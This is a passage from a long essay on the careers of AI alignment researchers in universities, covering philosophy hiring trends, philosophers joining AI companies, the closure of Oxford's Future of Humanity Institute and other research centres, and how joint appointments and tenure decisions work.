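Many philosophers dislike what the advertisements are doing to their discipline. One reader of Lassiter's article on Daily Nous estimated at a glance that there were more AI jobs in 2026 than aesthetics jobs in the previous ten years. The reader argued that the people hired will publish on AI and train students who do the same, so a couple of boom years could change philosophy for a long time even if the interest turns out to be a fad. Another reader, a US adjunct, advised job seekers to publish just enough on AI to satisfy a hiring committee and then return to whatever they preferred. Daniel Fogal, a bioethicist at NYU, worries that philosophers will feel pushed into AI against their long-term interests. He told either Moneywise or The Atlantic, whose reporting Moneywise relays, that the best philosophy tends to happen slowly.

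Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, thinks much of the activity is "catch-up". AI is a new area of applied philosophy, and he sees it as acquiring the jobs, journals and prizes that bioethics already has. This reasonably explains why a new field grows quickly for a while, but not when the growth should stop. Meyvis's point about the falling total also supports the critics more than it first seems to, because if departments cut other posts and kept the ones in AI, the other specialisms' share of jobs fell even without any new AI posts.

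Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, expects "a lot of weak appointments" because so few philosophers have real expertise in AI. Meyvis answers that almost nobody in any discipline has long experience with generative AI, and that philosophers have often done useful work on poorly understood subjects. Both could be right, since a field can need philosophers even if departments hire some poor ones. The shortage of experts helps an alignment researcher with good journal articles get a job, but it is less helpful when she comes up for tenure six years later, when few of her colleagues can judge her work and some may resent how she was hired. David Meltzer's department at Iowa State had similar second thoughts about physics education.

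### Philosophers at AI companies

Seth Lazar at the Australian National University and Simon Goldstein at the University of Hong Kong are among the philosophers with established university posts who have written on AI safety. Two others have recently decided to join Anthropic. Levinstein is leaving Illinois altogether. Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, announced in summer 2026 that he would work at the company on alignment and on the character of its models. He says he will keep teaching at NYU, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms &amp; Organizations* (2026).

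The same list names three other philosophers at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, including Gabriel, Adam Bales and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In the comments, the philosopher David Chalmers added Lisa Miracchi Titus, now at Meta. Frances Egan replied that Titus had been a tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Henry Shevlin joined DeepMind from Cambridge in May 2026 with the job title "Philosopher". NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* reports that he planned to keep his Cambridge roles part-time.

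Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, has called the departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging". In Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), Leiter dismisses this as obvious nonsense, because there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs. He is surely right about philosophy as a whole. Several of the best-known people at AI companies also had no professorship to leave. Amanda Askell came to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from a grant-maker he had joined full-time in 2019.

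The problem is worse for alignment than Leiter's argument suggests. A department that loses Levinstein can easily hire another philosopher, but will struggle to find one who has also tested lie detectors on language models. Even if it gets permission to refill the post, it may decide that it needs an ethicist more. Gabriel and Levinstein, who wrote two of the papers described above, both now work at companies. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that the companies were hiring good people who "probe the issues", not just people to do public relations. Shevlin was once his PhD student, so Godfrey-Smith isn't a neutral judge, but if he is right, the companies want the same people that a university would want for a post in alignment.

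### Cheap research, few posts

A philosopher of alignment can write about shutdown or fair principles without a GPU, and if she wants to run small tests, she can download open-weight models for free. Arizona State does not require philosophers to win outside funding or count its absence against them. A philosopher can refuse donors' money, which a computer scientist may need to pay students and run experiments, and still get tenure. If she does, her tenure committee does not have to ask whether a gift tied to effective altruism influenced her conclusions.

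A philosopher, however, has less access to the systems she writes about. She can answer some questions by reading published papers, but she can't find out that way whether a company's most capable model has stable goals. A collaborator in computer science can help with the experiments, but then they have to decide which department's publishing habits to follow. Working for a company gives her access but takes her away from the university for at least part of the week.

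The discipline is also small. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *HDS4 Philosophy Profile* counted about 744 American departments awarding philosophy degrees in autumn 2023, with a median of eight faculty members, including part-time staff. About 63% of faculty had tenure or were on the tenure track. A department of eight can probably spare one post for AI, and whoever holds it would have to teach the AI courses students want, most likely in ethics. Krueger chose a university mainly because he could train new researchers, but only 120 of the philosophy departments award PhDs, so professors in most of them can't supervise doctoral students.

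Some philosophy departments may close. In a July opinion piece, *The AI era is exactly the wrong time*, Oisín Keohane (2026) objects to the University of Dundee's proposal to close its philosophy programme just as technology companies are recruiting philosophers. Dundee does not have American-style tenure, so a philosopher there who worked on alignment would be as exposed to redundancy as one who worked on Plato.

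## What happens to alignment researchers in a dedicated interdisciplinary centre?

Philosophy departments expect journal articles and computer science departments expect conference papers, so a researcher whose work falls between the two may struggle in both. A dedicated interdisciplinary centre brings people from several disciplines together to work on the same questions, and it can hire someone for her ideas about alignment even if her work doesn't fit any department. But a centre usually can't grant tenure, and the university can stop it from hiring or close it.

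Oxford University housed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and later closed it. Former staff have described the institute's rise and fall in unusual detail, but the university has said very little. Centres at Berkeley, Toronto and Cambridge have closer ties to ordinary departments, and all three still seem to be open.

### Who controls a centre

A tenure case starts with a vote in a department, and most centres are not departments, so people in a centre tend to have one of two kinds of job. Professors keep their department posts and give the centre part of their time. Research staff work for the centre itself, usually on contracts that last only as long as a grant or gift pays for them. If the centre closes, the professors go back to their departments and the research staff have to find other work.

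The director usually chooses the topics and looks for donors, but the university is the legal employer and has to accept the money. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, roughly what an American university would call a department. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), describes how faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and how grants went into an account within the faculty. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails for the money to arrive.

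Researchers at FHI could not always expand their work, even with a willing donor. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. He had an offer of philanthropic money, but the expansion never happened. According to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university would have found the grant too difficult to administer, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

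Urbana-Champaign has looser rules for research professors, so a centre there with enough outside money could probably hire faster than FHI did, though not for tenure-track posts.

### From a three-year project to 40 staff

FHI opened in 2005 with three years of funding, a small part of a much larger gift to Oxford from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, recalls that they felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, meaning ones other academics would recognise as research. They also took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The appointment panels added to the pressure, because some new researchers had to produce work that the panels' outside members could understand.

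Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have been done to fulfil grants. But the output would have impressed a philosophy department that expects about six articles in six years, so FHI's researchers may have appealed most to ordinary departments when they had the least freedom in their research.

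Up to 2016, the Oxford Martin School (which James Martin had funded), the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors gave the Future of Humanity Institute about £4.4 million. In 2018, Open Philanthropy and the associated foundation Good Ventures promised up to £13.3 million, about three times as much. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), this was the largest donation in the history of the philosophy faculty. The donors committed £6 million immediately and set aside further funds for recruiting staff.

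FHI's researchers used their new freedom to do more of what they thought important. They did not have to teach, and they felt less and less pressure to publish in academic journals. FHI had already hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Although the institute cared little about academic credentials, its members also began to publish at AI conferences, partly because they needed conventional papers to convince the many people in AI who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety.

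Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors. One of its programmes gave promising young researchers two years to explore the institute's subjects. Most new staff received two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg defends this practice, arguing that short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people when the university made it almost impossible to fire anyone. He guesses that FHI offered to keep about 30% of the people it hired after their first contract.

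This was a sensible way for the institute to find good researchers, but roughly seven in ten researchers had to plan on leaving within three years. Some of them probably wanted to leave anyway. Assistant professors usually have six years to prove themselves, and about 64% of those in Kaminski and Geisler's study were promoted where they started. The two figures measure different things, but a tenure-track job was clearly more secure.

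FHI also had limited freedom to hire across disciplines. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to make a senior appointment if the candidate's home discipline belonged to another faculty. He also complains that FHI couldn't hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. An established computer scientist who wanted to work on alignment there would have had a hard time being hired, even though she had expertise that a philosophy faculty lacked.

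### The freeze and the closure

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says in its closing statement that the philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, which occasionally allowed exceptions after negotiation. Much of the £13.3 million from donors was never spent. Sandberg blames the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to handle recruitment. The donors had reserved much of the money for new staff, so FHI could hardly have spent it without hiring.

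The short contracts now hurt the institute, because people left and FHI generally couldn't replace them. Its largest team, which studied how governments and companies should govern AI, left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the programme for young researchers, resigned the same year. By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017.

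In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, told Ough that he first heard the news in March from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back.

Almost every detailed account of the dispute comes from FHI's side. All the former staff Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to throttle their work. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined an interview. Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research and that people elsewhere in the university would probably continue FHI's work. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team, but gave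 no reason.

The most specific explanation comes second-hand, from Bostrom. He told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. This is believable, because FHI had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it. But a gift of £13.3 million could presumably have paid for more administrators, so a staff shortage is unlikely to be the only reason.

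FHI's own behaviour was also partly to blame. The university complained that its staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These problems were petty, but there were apparently a lot of them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In an online discussion after the closure, he recalled that when he arrived in 2011, he could get nearly everything done through a monthly meeting with the faculty's head of administration. He doubted that this would still have worked in FHI's later years.

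Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism in his resignation letter. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg, the loyal author of the final report, admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics". Since he and a critic agree on this, FHI probably did neglect its relations with the university.

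Open Philanthropy, a donor, couldn't fix the Future of Humanity Institute's relationship with Oxford either. The institute asked it to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff say was badly received. Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, now wishes he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

A scandal made things worse near the end. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The freeze had begun more than two years before the scandal, so the email can't have caused it. It might have influenced the decision on contracts a few months later, but Bostrom says the university denied this when he asked.

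Staff discussed several ways to save FHI, including appointing a separate chief executive, moving to the physics faculty or one of Oxford's colleges, and leaving the university. Many were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. GovAI did so, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 the group's most productive research year so far. That is GovAI's own judgement, but the group clearly did well outside the university. This is good for research on AI governance but a loss for Oxford, since the aim of a stable university field would have been to keep such a group.

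### Would more journal articles have saved it?

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". This suggests that FHI might have survived if it had kept writing the legible papers of its early years.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018, was much like that. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good, and its staff published in leading journals such as Ethics, Noûs and the Journal of Philosophy. Ough pointed to it as a comparable organisation that had survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025 despite its publication record, and has not given a reason on its website. Its donors may have lost interest, or it may have had trouble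 with the university too.

Journal papers probably helped the careers of GPI's researchers. Elliott Thornley was on GPI's staff when he published his paper on AI shutdown in Philosophical Studies, and any philosophy hiring committee can count that paper. The same committee would find it harder to value two years of whiteboard discussions and policy briefings at FHI, however useful they were. GPI also ran a training programme for future economists, who went on to universities including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT.

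The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, FHI's early host, has outlasted both institutes. It opened at Oxford in 2003 and shared offices with FHI for years. It is now the Uehiro Oxford Institute, and the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* names professors of moral and applied philosophy as its outgoing and incoming directors. Practical ethics is much more familiar to philosophers than the long-term future of humanity, and that may have mattered as much to the centre's survival as how it was run.

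### Centres with closer ties to departments

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley works on alignment more directly than the other centres here. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, or about $1.1 million a year (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*). The funder hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject.

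CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, already had tenure in computer science and a named chair in engineering. If CHAI lost all its grants, he would still be a Berkeley professor and could still supervise students. The centre is also part of Berkeley's AI research laboratory, according to its executive director's profile, *Mark Nitzberg*. Its researchers work alongside computer scientists who can teach them to write conference papers and may later write recommendation letters for them. The same profile lists a publication from June 2025, so CHAI has apparently outlived its first five-year grant by several years. It is less clear what would happen after Russell leaves. The department could fill his post with someone who has no interest in alignment, and grant-funded research staff could not keep the centre going for long by themselves.

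The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society has a wider subject, closer to responsible AI than to alignment. It began with a $100 million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, then the largest donation in the university's history. The institute received only part of the gift, because much of it was for a 750,000-square-foot complex that would also house start-ups and biomedical research.

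The Schwartz Reisman Institute recruits most of its senior people from within the University of Toronto. Its first director, Gillian Hadfield, was a professor of law and management and held one of its named chairs (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director*, 2019). The present director, David Lie, is a professor of electrical and computer engineering who is also appointed in computer science and law (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Who We Are*). Eight Toronto faculty members led the institute's research projects in 2025–26, two of them new to the role (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects*). The institute also announced fifteen graduate fellows for 2026–27 (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What’s Happening*).

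This arrangement is much safer for the professors, who would keep their jobs if the institute closed. It has also let the institute change directors, which FHI never did. But it does little for an alignment researcher who has no job yet, because the institute mostly supports people a Toronto department has already hired. An institute can also be healthy without doing much alignment research. The projects for 2025–26 covered trust, creative teaching, AI agents, democratic fairness and relationships between people and machines, and perhaps only the work on agents is close to alignment.

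Cambridge has two centres in this area. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up, dates from 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in 2016 with unusually long-term funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the money would support the centre for ten years, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Russell at Berkeley and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, granted £10 million, according to the University of Cambridge. CFI's first director, Huw Price, already held an established chair in philosophy.

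Price described CFI as a set of projects, each with an academic leader and most with at least one postdoctoral researcher, so many of the jobs funded by its ten-year grant were ordinary temporary posts. The executive director's job can be temporary too. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* offered it at 60% of full time for one year from January 2026, and only to people who already worked at the university. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams* reports that Adams, who founded a research organisation on AI governance, would act as executive director while Stephen Cave, CFI's academic director, helped to run the wider institute.

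CFI's ten-year grant is ending about now, and its place in a larger Cambridge institute may help it survive. The university also presents the centre to potential donors. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists branches at Imperial and Berkeley but no longer lists one at Oxford.

In the table, a dash marks missing evidence.

| Centre | Known funding | Who works there | Permanent posts it pays for | Latest known position |
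|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | About £4.4 million from its main early sources; up to £13.3 million promised in 2018 | About 40 staff at its peak, many on contracts of two or three years | – | Closed in April 2024 |
| CHAI, Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years from 2016 | Director has tenure in computer science | – | Apparently open in 2025 |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute, Toronto | Part of a $100 million gift | Director and eight research leads from Toronto's faculty in 2025–26 | – | Open in 2026 |
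| CFI, Cambridge | £10 million over ten years | Established academics lead projects; most projects employ postdocs | – | Open in 2026, with a temporary executive director |

The column of dashes matters because a centre that pays for even two permanent posts has something to build on when a grant ends, and some of these centres may pay for none. The identifiable secure jobs belong to professors in departments, most of whom the university would have kept without the centre.

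### What a centre does for a career

In a 2004 study of six interdisciplinary centres outside AI, Diana Rhoten found that they were loose networks of individuals more than cohesive groups, and that 30% of researchers felt the interdisciplinary work had not helped their careers. The 30% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people in ordinary departments feel the same about their own research, and the study is more than twenty years old. But loose ties would be a serious failing in a centre, since bringing people together is the main reason to have one.

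FHI doesn't seem to have had this problem. Sandberg writes that he often failed to reach his own office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way. He loved the institute, but Ough's interviews give a similar picture. Everyone worked in the same cramped, whiteboard-covered rooms, and few had a department to go to. Toronto's research leads have offices, students and teaching in their own departments, so they may need to make more effort to meet. A departmental post gives a professor a secure job, but it could also mean she visits the centre only once a fortnight.

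Many people from FHI went on to do important work, often outside universities. Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Toby Ord stayed at Oxford, at the Martin School. Ough chose these examples because they are interesting, so they are weak evidence about the average member of staff, but they fit an institute that prized ideas over credentials. A few years at a centre like FHI could prepare someone very well for a safety team at a company but rather poorly for a tenure-track post.

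Someone who wants a tenure-track post has to start publishing early. Suppose a philosopher joins a centre in autumn 2026 on a three-year contract. She will need to apply for jobs in autumn 2028, which gives her two years to get papers accepted. A few rejections from slow journals could take up one of those years. She can manage this if she arrives with drafts and has no teaching. If she spends the first year exploring a new field, which the centre may have hired her to do, she will probably apply with little more than her doctoral work.

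### Freedom, speed and numbers

Supporters of centres argue that they let researchers choose unfashionable topics, move quickly and work alongside enough like-minded people to make progress.

FHI is good evidence that a dedicated centre can give researchers the freedom to pursue long, risky projects. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. An assistant professor of philosophy who spent five years this way, on a subject most academics considered fringe, would have taken a huge risk with her tenure case. But FHI had to find donors who would pay for this freedom. Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to look for funding that lasts and comes with few restrictions on topic, even if the total is smaller. CFI's ten-year grant fits his advice on duration. FHI's much larger gift was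 of limited use once the university stopped it from hiring.

The argument that centres are faster is weaker. A centre can start a project without waiting for a department to approve a faculty line, and it can offer two-year contracts fairly easily when the university cooperates. FHI's staff evidently worked fast, but they depended on a slow university for every contract and payment, and their own speed seems to have made them less patient with it. From 2020 they could hardly hire at all. A department under the same hiring freeze would also have suffered, but its permanent staff would still have been there when the freeze ended.

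A centre can employ more alignment researchers than a department can. Few departments would give more than one or two posts to alignment, and most philosophy departments are too small to do so. FHI had enough people for separate teams on AI safety, AI governance and biological risks. It lost much of its staff in about two years because few of its researchers had a reason to stay or a contract that let them.

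A university that wanted many researchers and some permanence could give a centre a few tenured professors and employ the other researchers on longer contracts, perhaps five years instead of two or three. The professors could defend the centre in faculty meetings, which Bostrom rarely did, supervise doctoral students, and stay if a donor left. But their posts would have to belong to departments, so the centre would still need to persuade the philosophers or computer scientists whose rules it had hoped to avoid.

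## Who decides on tenure when a post spans two departments?

A centre that wants tenured professors has to find them a department, and an alignment researcher who writes both philosophy and machine-learning papers could belong to two. Universities sometimes offer such people a joint appointment, in which two academic units share one faculty post. Each unit pays part of the salary and gets part of the teaching. Each may also hold its own vote on tenure, unless the university has settled beforehand how tenure will be decided.

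### Shared salaries and courtesy titles

The CRA's 2008 *Promotion and Tenure of Interdisciplinary Faculty* advises computer science departments on joint posts. It draws on the experience of many department heads, including its two authors, who knew of no definitive research on the subject. It distinguishes posts that more than one department pays for from "dry" or "courtesy" appointments. A second department that gives a professor a courtesy appointment may let her supervise its students, but it provides no funding for the post and normally has no vote on her tenure.

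The two kinds of joint appointment are hard to tell apart from outside. Toronto lists Duvenaud under both computer science and statistics, for example, but his titles don't show which department pays him. A candidate with an offer should ask which department holds the faculty line.

A real split is much more demanding, especially before tenure. The two departments may pay over nine or twelve months, expect different amounts of teaching and have different rules on start-up money. The professor can easily have more than one person's share of committee work, and neither department may see her as a full member. Most seriously, she may have to satisfy two tenure committees with different standards. Universities have several ways to reduce this problem. The last column of the table is partly inference.

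| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides on tenure | Main risk for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy title in a second department | First department | First department | Her work in the second field earns little credit |
| Tenure in both departments | Both | Both, through two committees or one shared committee | The departments disagree |
| Tenure track in one, renewable post in the other | Both | First department | The second department ends its share |
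| One department at first, joint post after tenure | First department, later both | First department | She neglects the second field for six years |

If both departments must grant tenure, the CRA recommended a single committee with members from each. It also preferred a 75/25 split to an equal one, because it makes clear which department is in charge of reviews and paperwork. An equal split could leave an alignment researcher who works in two fields with neither department taking responsibility for her, even though it sounds fairer.

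### The written agreement

The two departments should sign a memorandum of understanding when they hire a joint faculty member, and she should have a copy. According to the CRA, it should state how much of her time each department gets, who pays for start-up costs and any summer salary, and what she will teach. It should also detail the third-year and tenure reviews, including the timetable and how the departments will choose the committee. A written agreement matters partly because the heads who agreed to it may have stepped down by the time she comes up for tenure.

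The clause most likely to save a joint appointee's job covers "retreat rights", which determine what happens if one department grants tenure and the other refuses. The department that grants tenure might promise to raise its share of the post to 100%. That costs money, so at a university like Urbana-Champaign, where the provost controls faculty lines, the department heads would be wise to get the provost's approval as well.

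Guidance from the American Psychological Association (2013) includes a checklist for joint appointments from the University of Southern California. *Interdisciplinary Research* (Zierler, Posner and Summerside, 2024), from the University of Washington, offers wording for tenure criteria and helps candidates write a "self advocacy statement". The University of Arizona's *Guidelines for Acknowledgment and Evaluation of Faculty Participation in Graduate Interdisciplinary Programs* (2026) go back to a 1992 policy that promotion reviews should recognise interdisciplinary activities. A candidate can cite a general policy like this, but an agreement that specifies who will vote, and on what, protects her better.

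### Letters from two fields

Specialists who write tenure letters may recognise only part of an interdisciplinary candidate's work. The CRA gave the example of a roboticist who publishes in computer science and mechanical engineering. A senior mechanical engineer might look only at her mechanical engineering journal papers and conclude that she has done too little. Reviewers in machine learning and in philosophy could each reach the same conclusion about an alignment researcher who publishes in both fields.

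The CRA proposed asking each letter writer to judge the candidate from their own field, while recognising that she has also worked in another. An expert from the second discipline should help choose the writers and explain that field's habits to the committee, such as which conferences matter and which professors are harsh about everyone. The expert can also help at the third-year review, so that the candidate doesn't discover in her fifth year that her department ignores some of her publications.

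In *External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions*, Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues analysed 995 letters about 195 candidates at one American research university and found that the letters reflected characteristics of their writers. If a department follows the advice of Amato and colleagues and asks for four or five letters, a candidate who works in two fields would get only two or three from each, and one unsympathetic philosopher could write half the letters on the candidate's philosophy.

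### The CRA's advice in 2008 and 2025

The CRA's 2008 memo was mainly about procedure. Besides the committee and the letters, the CRA recommended two or more mentors, extra start-up money where grants are hard to find, and more time to prepare the tenure case. Amato and colleagues cite the memo in their September 2025 guidance but say more about what a committee should count toward tenure.

They recommend a written assessment plan when a candidate's field has different norms. For a joint appointee, the natural place for that plan is the hiring agreement. They also want committees to accept other kinds of output as "first-order contributions" where appropriate. A computer science department could then count a philosophy article among an alignment researcher's main works.

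Their third piece of advice concerns reputation. Universities often require national or international prominence in a single discipline, but an interdisciplinary researcher may have more modest standing in several neighbouring communities. She might review for NeurIPS and help edit a philosophy journal's special issue without being a leading figure in either field. Amato and colleagues treat this as a different way to show leadership. A sceptical committee could reply that modest standing in two fields doesn't amount to prominence, so her letter writers would need to explain what she contributed to each.

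Interdisciplinary hires have also become more ordinary. Of 65 advertisements posted on the CRA's job page over a month around the end of 2007, 24 were for a specific interdisciplinary area or mentioned interdisciplinary skills. By 2025 Amato and colleagues considered many, if not most, parts of computing research interdisciplinary, and thought that computing's norms had become less firm as a result. Some areas now give papers a journal-style review before they are presented at a conference, which helps colleagues from fields that require journal articles. But the 2025 guidance leaves out the single committee and retreat rights, so anyone negotiating a joint post still needs the older memo.

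### Fewer papers, or less chance of tenure?

Ian Goldin, who directed the Oxford Martin School, an early funder of FHI, considered multidisciplinary research bad for junior faculty. According to Higher Ed Dive, he thought it was hard to fund and publish. Researchers have since measured whether it leads to fewer papers and worse jobs, but have rarely measured its effect on tenure.

In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015; final version 2017), Leahey, Beckman and Stanko studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centres with links to industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article from 0 to 1, with higher scores for articles whose references came from more disciplines and from disciplines that were further apart. A rise of 0.10 in a scientist's average score went with 9.6% fewer papers over a career and 6.2% more citations, according to Leahey's *The Perks and Perils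 of Interdisciplinary Research* (2018).

The estimates in the 2015 draft differ slightly but indicate the scale. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity had 24 articles and 297 citations, while one at the 20th percentile had 26 articles and 253 citations. A computer science committee that reads only a candidate's best three to five papers would hardly notice a difference of two articles. In philosophy, 9.6% of six articles is a little over half an article, which could matter to someone close to the minimum if the result applies to philosophers, whom the study did not cover.

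The drop in output came from combining distant disciplines within a paper. Scientists who worked in several disciplines but kept each paper within one published more. The drop was smaller for people who kept working with the same collaborators. Reviewers did not seem to be the problem. A comparison of 711 articles showed no link between an article's interdisciplinarity score and its time under review. The articles came from only two journals, so this is weak evidence against Goldin's complaint about publishing.

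Leahey and David McBee also interviewed 18 scholars in English, history and philosophy who had trained in a second discipline after getting tenure. Most (78%) said that interdisciplinary work took extra time. One philosopher who was learning law called the amount of reading on any topic "just bewildering". These scholars could work slowly because they already had permanent jobs. An assistant professor who took two years to learn a second field would use a third of her time before the tenure decision.

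A joint appointment may take up time even if the research is no harder. Leahey and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that Stanford professors published less after taking one. Amato and colleagues warn that split appointments leave less time for work that counts towards promotion.

Two larger studies followed people at earlier stages. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined 32,977 people who finished PhDs between 2005 and 2018 and got tenure-track jobs at 355 American universities. It used a similar 0-to-1 score and controlled for the standing of the PhD university, among other things. In four of five broad fields, a score 0.1 higher went with 10.5% to 13.1% lower odds of a first job at a top-5% university. The exception was mathematics and computing, which is encouraging for alignment researchers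 in computer science. The disadvantage appeared mainly among people who stayed in the field of their PhD, so it may not apply to a philosopher who joins a computer science department. The sample also excludes people who never got a tenure-track job.

*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) followed 154,021 researchers with biomedical PhDs and counted a publishing career as over after five years without a paper. Half of the 1% with the most interdisciplinary early work had stopped publishing within about eight years. It took more than 20 years for half of those with moderately interdisciplinary early work to stop. The gap is large, but it concerns extreme cases in biomedicine. Some of those who stopped may have taken good jobs in companies, and the study doesn't show how many came up for tenure.

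*How Interdisciplinary Research Affects Tenure Decision at Elite Economics Departments*, a preprint that has not passed peer review, is the one direct test of whether such research affects tenure. It covers 553 tenure-track economists at 50 leading North American universities between 2000 and 2024. The study matched economists who did interdisciplinary research with otherwise similar ones who did not, and found no significant difference in tenure. With so few people, though, it could have missed a moderate effect. Articles in the top five economics journals did significantly improve the odds. This may mean that departments tolerate interdisciplinary work from someone who has also published what they normally require.

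Interviews suggest that departments discourage many people from interdisciplinary research well before a tenure vote. For *Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order*, Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland (2025) interviewed 59 department heads, centre directors and untenured faculty at a prestigious private American university. They describe how department members justified keeping interdisciplinary research out of the years before tenure. If assistant professors go along with this, those who reach a tenure vote will have fairly conventional files, and comparing tenure rates will show little harm. An alignment researcher could win tenure this way while postponing the work she was hired to do.

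### An invented case

Petra, an invented example, has a joint appointment, half in computer science and half in philosophy. Her best conference paper is about reward learning, in which an AI system infers people's preferences from their behaviour or judgements. She and three co-authors show that a system trained on feedback from people who disagree can end up with goals that none of those people hold. Her best journal article, which she wrote alone, defends value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values and no single scale for weighing them. She has two more conference papers with the same team and two more journal articles that she wrote alone, all of similar quality.

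The computer scientists count three papers in her record. They enjoyed her articles but treat them as a sideline because the articles contain no experiment, theorem or system. Under the CRA's advice, three excellent papers could be enough, but the department compares her with a colleague who has twenty, and a narrow majority votes for her.

The philosophers count three articles, half the number that Arizona State advises. They don't know how hard it is to get a paper into NeurIPS, and they give her a quarter of the credit for each conference paper because it has four authors. Their total is 3.75 publications, and they vote against her.

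Three publications in half an appointment is the same pace as six in a full one, but neither department adjusted its standard. Amato and colleagues tell committees to adjust their expectations for people whose appointments are partly at another type of institution, and the same reasoning should apply to someone whose appointment is split between two departments. Petra's contract doesn't cover disagreements between departments, so the dean has to decide what happens.

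Suppose the departments had signed a proper agreement when they hired Petra. Computer science, with a 75% share, would have led the case, and a single committee of three computer scientists and two philosophers would have made the recommendation. The agreement would have counted conference papers and journal articles equally and had each judged by people who know that kind of publication. The same file would then have contained six good publications, and Petra would very probably have gotten tenure. If philosophy later refused to keep its share, computer science would have to take on her whole salary.

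Even with the agreement, a college committee could find her record thin in both fields. Retreat rights also make it easier for the philosophers to reject her, since she would keep her job and their department would get back a quarter of a salary.

Petra's file is also unusually easy to divide, because each publication clearly belongs to one field. If she wrote a paper that used value pluralism to design a new way of learning rewards, it might be her best contribution to alignment. Going by Leahey's evidence, it would probably take longer to write than a paper in one field and attract more citations. But neither the computer scientists nor the philosophers could judge all of it, and the few people who could may well have written papers with her.

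## Do cluster hires bring in alignment faculty who stay?

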